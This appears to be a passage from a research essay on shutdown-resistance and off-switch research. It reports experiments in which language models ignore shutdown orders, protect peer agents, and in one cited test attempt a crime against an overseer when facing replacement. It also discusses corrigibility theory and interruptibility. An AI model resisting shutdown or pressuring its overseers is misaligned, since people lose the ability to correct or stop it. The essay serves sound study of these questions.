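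ShutdownMod covers only what happens after the request arrives. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a request would score as fully compliant, even though it would violate the 2015 requirement not to manipulate its programmers. The experiment was also designed around goals supplied by the recordings, not any goals the models may have acquired in training. Because the researchers blocked all commands, they counted a model as stopping if it said it would stop.

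### Unfinished work, unclear orders or self-preservation?

An agent can ignore a shutdown order for several reasons, though these experiments are sometimes taken together as evidence of a survival drive. Each reason predicts different behavior. If the agent is trying to complete a task, resistance should disappear once the task is done. If the order is unclear, clearer wording should remove the resistance. If the agent values staying on for its own sake, it should resist even with nothing left to do, and more strongly when the shutdown is permanent.

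Palisade's trials combine the first two explanations. The models had an unfinished job and two conflicting instructions, and the DeepMind results show that removing either the job or the conflict was enough to make three models comply. Unclear wording is a less convincing explanation for Grok 4, which still resisted in about 70% of trials under two increasingly explicit instructions. ShutdownMod adds doubt about who sent the order, and signatures mostly resolve that doubt.

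Anthropic's 2025 tests are harder to interpret. The company gave models a goal and control of a fictional firm's email. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that when Claude Opus 4 learned that an AI with different goals would replace it, it attempted a crime against the person in charge in 96% of cases. The scenarios gave the model reason to think ethical strategies would fail. The setup also combined shutdown with loss of the goal, so it can't show whether an agent is protecting itself or its goal; for the parcel robot, for example, resisting is worth 8 in both cases.

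The best evidence for something like self-preservation comes from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark by Matteo Migliarini and five colleagues. It puts a model in two roles and measures whether its judgments contradict each other, so the result doesn't depend on the model's stated preferences. Of the 23 models tested, most of those trained to follow instructions showed the bias at a rate above 40%. A comparison with a neutral observer indicated that ordinary caution about change couldn't explain the bias, which persisted even when keeping the old system carried an explicit security risk.

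Even here, a preference for survival is only one possible explanation. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure captures choices, not underlying motivations, and that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. More time to reason significantly reduced the bias, as did a framing that stressed continuity of identity. A change of wording should not so easily weaken a fixed drive to survive, but it might weaken a habit of defending one's own position, which models could have learned from the many examples in human writing.

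Unfinished work can't explain the Stuttgart and Oxford result either, and its rate rose when the shutdown was more final. But the agents were protecting one another, and giving them an unrelated task nearly stopped the behavior. Together, the experiments are good evidence that models sometimes put a task ahead of an order to stop, and that wording has a large effect. The evidence that any of them values its own continued operation is weak.

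### Who ran the experiments

Palisade is easy to classify as safety-motivated, since it raised money for 2026 under the title "Help keep AI under human control". ShutdownMod lists a more typical mixture of affiliations: the University of Washington, the National University of Singapore, Imperial College London, an organization called SEAR, and MATS, a training program for alignment researchers where the first author was based. The paper warns in its introduction that agents that resist shutdown could cause "major catastrophes", so by its stated aims it is safety-motivated, regardless of its authors' affiliations.

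| Work | Where the authors worked | Connection to AI safety | Did the researchers train the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish | Palisade Research | Employer | No |
| Google DeepMind | An AI company | A reply to a safety experiment | No |
| Potter and colleagues | Berkeley and Santa Cruz | The subject; no safety organization as employer | No |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | Stuttgart and Oxford | The subject; no safety organization as employer | No |
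| Biyani and colleagues | Three universities, MATS and SEAR | Stated aim and, for the first author, MATS | No |
| Thornley and colleagues | MIT, Imperial, Brown, New College of Florida; one independent | Stated aim | Yes |

The university studies of agents that protect one another are the best evidence that the experiments have drawn academics in. They don't settle whether mainstream academics have joined, because counting as mainstream depends on grants as well as employers. The off-switch paper also came from a university, and safety funders helped pay for it. The definition also excludes safety-motivated work, and a paper qualifies as safety-motivated if its introduction mentions loss of control. Papers about models that evade shutdown will probably all do that, so a researcher who had never thought about AI risk before 2025 would stop counting as mainstream with a first paper on the subject.

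Individual newcomers have also appeared. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, which is on the ICML website for 2026, proposes grouping the recent findings into three stages, from models that protect themselves to models that protect others. *The Veto Variable*, by a mathematician at Eastern University in Pennsylvania, outside the usual centers of this research, argues that an agent that is certain of its goal benefits from making a human override less likely. Others enter through the safety movement's courses. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a participant's one-week attempt to reproduce Palisade's experiment during a December 2025 training sprint.

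The experiments have attracted people partly because a beginner could attempt this in a week. Testing a finished model requires a prompt, an account with the company that runs it and a way to count the answers. Studying a shutdown incentive in a learning agent means training many agents, changing the reward or how much they lose by interfering, and measuring how their behavior responds. Almost none of the recent work does this. Researchers who prompt a commercial model usually don't know what rewards shaped it, so unlike with the parcel robot, they can't calculate what it would lose by being shut down.

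Cullen and colleagues are the main exception. They studied incentives as well as behavior by changing the reward to train agents with no preference about how long they run. But Elliott Thornley and Christos Ziakas co-wrote both papers on that method, as well as ShutdownMod, so some of the apparent growth across several universities comes from one collaboration with changing co-authors.

Most of the RL researchers who might have been expected to respond have not. Nobody who wrote the papers on time limits, survival bias or learning from interventions also co-wrote Palisade's study, the peer-preservation paper, Migliarini's benchmark or ShutdownMod. It may be too early to expect a response, since a research group can take a year or more to change direction and most of these results are newer than that. These researchers could also reasonably reply that they can learn little about the agents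 they train from a language model that misreads a budget warning. The experiments have drawn more people into studying whether AI systems stop when told to, but most of the newcomers study language models, and few study what makes an agent gain by staying on.

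## Would the results have appeared without safety-motivated researchers?

Few outsiders have studied the subject, but this does not prove that its results depended on safety-motivated researchers. Three questions need separate answers: whether anyone else would have found a given result, how much later, and whether they would have been asking the same question. RL researchers who corrected survival bias, for example, calculated a shutdown incentive, but they did so to repair a reward function.

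Suppose someone published a result in 2016 that others would have reached in 2025. The nine-year lead mattered only if other people corrected the result, extended it or built something with it before 2025. Nobody knows when others would have reached it, so credit for earliness has to be an average over guesses. Someone who thinks 2018 and 2025 equally likely should credit the early researchers with five and a half years.

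The answer also depends on whether one imagines removing the researchers or only their concern about AI risk. Without that concern, Russell and his Berkeley colleagues would presumably still have studied how robots learn from people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gave two reasons for the work: the long-term future of humanity, for which it cited Bostrom, and "short-term utility for the design of usable AI systems", such as self-driving cars and personal assistants. The short-term reason alone could have justified the paper.

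### An assistant with a hidden goal to infer

A similar model did come from researchers with no stated interest in catastrophic risk. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) was meant for software that opens doors, sorts email and finds folders. The researchers worked at Oregon State and Indiana universities, with money from the US National Science Foundation and military research agencies. The same four people had presented the basic idea in a 2007 paper with the same title.

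Their model is a hidden-goal MDP, an MDP in which the assistant cannot observe the user's goal. The user and the assistant take turns. The assistant sees everything the user does, updates the probability of each goal, and then helps or does nothing. It earns reward by the user's standards, as the robot does in CIRL.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of their own framework. The main difference is that Fern's user follows a fixed policy and is "oblivious" to the assistant, whereas the human in CIRL may change her behavior to teach the robot. In one CIRL example, a human can make two items, and then a robot can make either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, and a robot that has learned only that she prefers paperclips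 then makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that interprets this as a signal to make both then makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 3.2.

Fern's user would never do this, but Fern and colleagues wrote in 2014 that it would be interesting to drop the assumption of an oblivious user if the problem remained solvable. Because that step had already been suggested and had practical uses, something like CIRL would probably have appeared within a few years even if no one had been worried about AI risk.

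### The missing switch

The off-switch is different. Fern and colleagues prove their strongest results for a restricted model in which the user accepts good help and can ignore bad help without penalty. Suppose the user wants one of eight equally likely folders, and the assistant offers shortcuts. Each time she rejects one, the total probability of the goals that still fit her behavior falls by at least half. After three rejections only one folder is left, so the assistant makes at most three wrong offers.

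When the user rejects a shortcut, the assistant learns what she wants, much as the robot in the off-switch game learns from the human pressing the switch. But the assistant cannot stop her from rejecting it and has no reason to try, since a wrong offer does no harm to either of them beyond the missed chance to help. Fern and colleagues also mention that an assistant might ask the user a question, but they left such actions out of their experiments.

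The general model could have represented an off-switch without any new mathematics. In the gardening robot example, the hidden goal could be either to remove the tree (probability 0.6) or to keep it (0.4). One added action would let the owner switch the robot off, and another would let the robot disable the switch. If she presses the switch exactly when she wants to keep the tree, waiting is worth 6 and acting is worth 2, the same as in the 2016 game. It doesn't matter that the user in Fern's model never teaches the robot, because the game ends after she makes one decision.

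Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against treating the human as an ordinary part of the environment, but their warning is about someone who decides at random, like the owner who tosses a coin. The actions of Fern's user depend on her goal, so the warning doesn't apply to her.

The necessary model therefore existed in 2007, and there is no sign that anyone working on assistants added an off switch to it in the nine years before the off-switch game. The Berkeley group knew of the older work, since *The Off-Switch Game* cites the 2014 paper. They used an existing kind of model to ask a question that its inventors had no reason to ask.

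Later research on assistants continued in the earlier direction. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant is uncertain about a person's biases as well as her goals, but it can only give advice. In *NOPA* (2023), a household helper receives reward when the person's goal is reached and loses some for each action it takes. An assistant that can only advise or fetch things is not very dangerous, so its designers mostly need it to guess accurately what the person wants.

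One of Fern's co-authors, Prasad Tadepalli, later worked on shutdown. He helped Turner write both of the power-seeking papers, more than a decade after he began working on helpful assistants. One career is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that few researchers asked about shutdown even though many had the tools to study it.

### Interruptibility needed little new mathematics

Safe interruptibility was even closer to existing knowledge. Orseau and Armstrong found that Q-learning already had the property and that Sarsa needed only a small change. An RL researcher who asked the question could have found much of the answer quickly, although the result for idealized agents took more work.

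Someone might also have asked the question for practical reasons. Armstrong said in a Future of Humanity Institute announcement that interruptibility is useful for many current agents, especially when an agent should not learn from particular experiences during training. The imaginary factory robot that workers keep pausing is such a case. In 2017, a year after Orseau and Armstrong's paper, Pardo and colleagues published a correction for time limits that has a similar effect on what an agent learns from being stopped. So without safety researchers, the software fix might have come only a year or two later. But Pardo and colleagues were dealing with a clock that the agent can't affect, and would have had no reason to ask whether an agent might learn to disable a button.

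The EPFL paper on several learning agents also came out in 2017, but it doesn't count as a second independent discovery, because it credits Orseau and Armstrong with the concept, adapts their definition, and recalls the newspaper stories about "Google's big red button". Its authors' background in fault-tolerant computing might eventually have led them to malicious operators by another route. But without Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 result, this one would probably have come later or not at all.

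### What others did with the results

If a result's early arrival is valuable because of what people built on it, we can look for that value in the papers that cite it. Searches for research on shutdown and interruption returned the twelve papers below, each listed under the work it mainly discusses.

| Cited work | Extend, apply or test it | Dispute its guarantee | Only mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
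| *The Off-Switch Game* | Wängberg and colleagues; Garber and colleagues; Benavoli and colleagues; Overman and Bayati; Nayebi | Carey; Neth | None |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | The EPFL paper; Leike and colleagues; Riedl and Harrison; Langlois and Everitt | None | *Distributional AGI Safety* |

Eleven of the twelve do more than mention the result, but that share is not representative, because the sample came from a search for follow-up work. A full list of citations would surely contain many passing mentions. The sample does show that both papers led to further research, including two critical papers on the off-switch game within about a year.

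Some of the extensions go well beyond the original proofs. Overman and Bayati used a gridworld to illustrate the oversight game, but their main test used two language models of 30 billion parameters each, one playing the agent and the other the human. The tasks involved tools and vague instructions, such as to give guests access to a smart lock, with no indication of which guests. The models learned to ask and to oversee mostly at the risky steps, and safety violations fell.

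However, most of this work came from the researchers who started it or people close to them. Benavoli's group and the EPFL team are the clearest outsiders in the table. CIRL followed a similar pattern. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) made the framework practical for larger problems, and three of the four researchers who introduced CIRL worked on it. The earlier method had to choose a human action for every possible goal at once, so 5 actions and 10 goals gave 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, combinations. The new method can avoid this exponential growth because the human knows her own goal and everything the robot knows. It also doesn't need to assume that she is rational.

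Mainstream researchers had a chance to notice shutdown incentives through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a general overview of the field, summarizes CIRL in its discussion of learning rewards. The framework is still used under the name "assistance games", for example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), where a robot has to work out which shape a human is building from blocks.

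If the off-switch game had first appeared in 2025, researchers would have started looking for its weaknesses about nine years later than they did. That head start was probably the most valuable result of its early publication. By 2017, anyone thinking of relying on the game's guarantee could read about its problems with unreliable humans and programming errors.

### "Holtman's neglected result"

Publishing a result early achieves little if hardly anyone reads it. Holtman, a systems architect who funded his own research, built a compensating term into a safety layer. In comments on the forum LessWrong, he was amused to learn that people had started calling this "Holtman's neglected result". He partly blamed the dense mathematics of his paper for the neglect. He was more upset that readers had also somewhat neglected his next two papers, which presented the same results more accessibly.

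Holtman's explanation is that many people in the safety community believed nobody knew how to build a corrigible agent, and so didn't look. When he asked why they believed this, they usually cited MIRI but turned out not to have read its technical papers. He points out that MIRI never proved corrigibility impossible. In his view, the 2015 paper showed only that one approach failed. He adds that a critic can always invent an environment that breaks a given design and go on calling the problem unsolved.

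Holtman, as the author, is not the best judge of why others ignored his work. Some readers may have understood the proof but thought its assumptions too strong. Still, the people who ignored it considered the problem urgent and shared Holtman's aims, so safety motivation isn't enough to get a result used. If someone else had first published the same design in 2026, others would have built much the same things.

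### Perhaps little would have been lost

Outsiders may have written so few papers because the work was of little use to them. Engineers tend to adopt a result that solves a problem they have, as they did with corrections for time limits and survival bias. Holtman gives this objection some support when he says that practitioners use existing technology to build corrigible agents "all the time", and that meeting the 2015 definition adds little or no overhead in current systems. Turner later called his original theory practically irrelevant to alignment. On this view, the fact that nobody else would have done the work is a reason to doubt that it was needed.

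The objection is strong against claims that the theory has already made AI systems safer, since there is hardly any evidence for them, but it is weaker against the theory itself. Results about agents that understand their off-switches become useful only if people build such agents, so it is unsurprising that people building robot arms and lunar landers had little demand for them. Holtman's experience also suggests that a paper can go unread for reasons unrelated to its value.

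We also can't observe what outsiders would have done if no safety researchers had worked on shutdown. Some may have avoided the subject because safety researchers were already studying it, which would make those researchers look more necessary than they were. Others, like the EPFL team, came to the subject through safety researchers.

Any estimate of the delay is very rough because there is so little evidence. Nobody added a switch to Fern's model in nine years. If the chance of someone doing so was the same every year, the probability of nine empty years would be about 4% at a 30% annual chance, 39% at 10%, and 83% at 2%. The gap is therefore evidence against the idea that others were about to ask the question in 2016, but it is little help in deciding between an average further wait of ten years and one of fifty.
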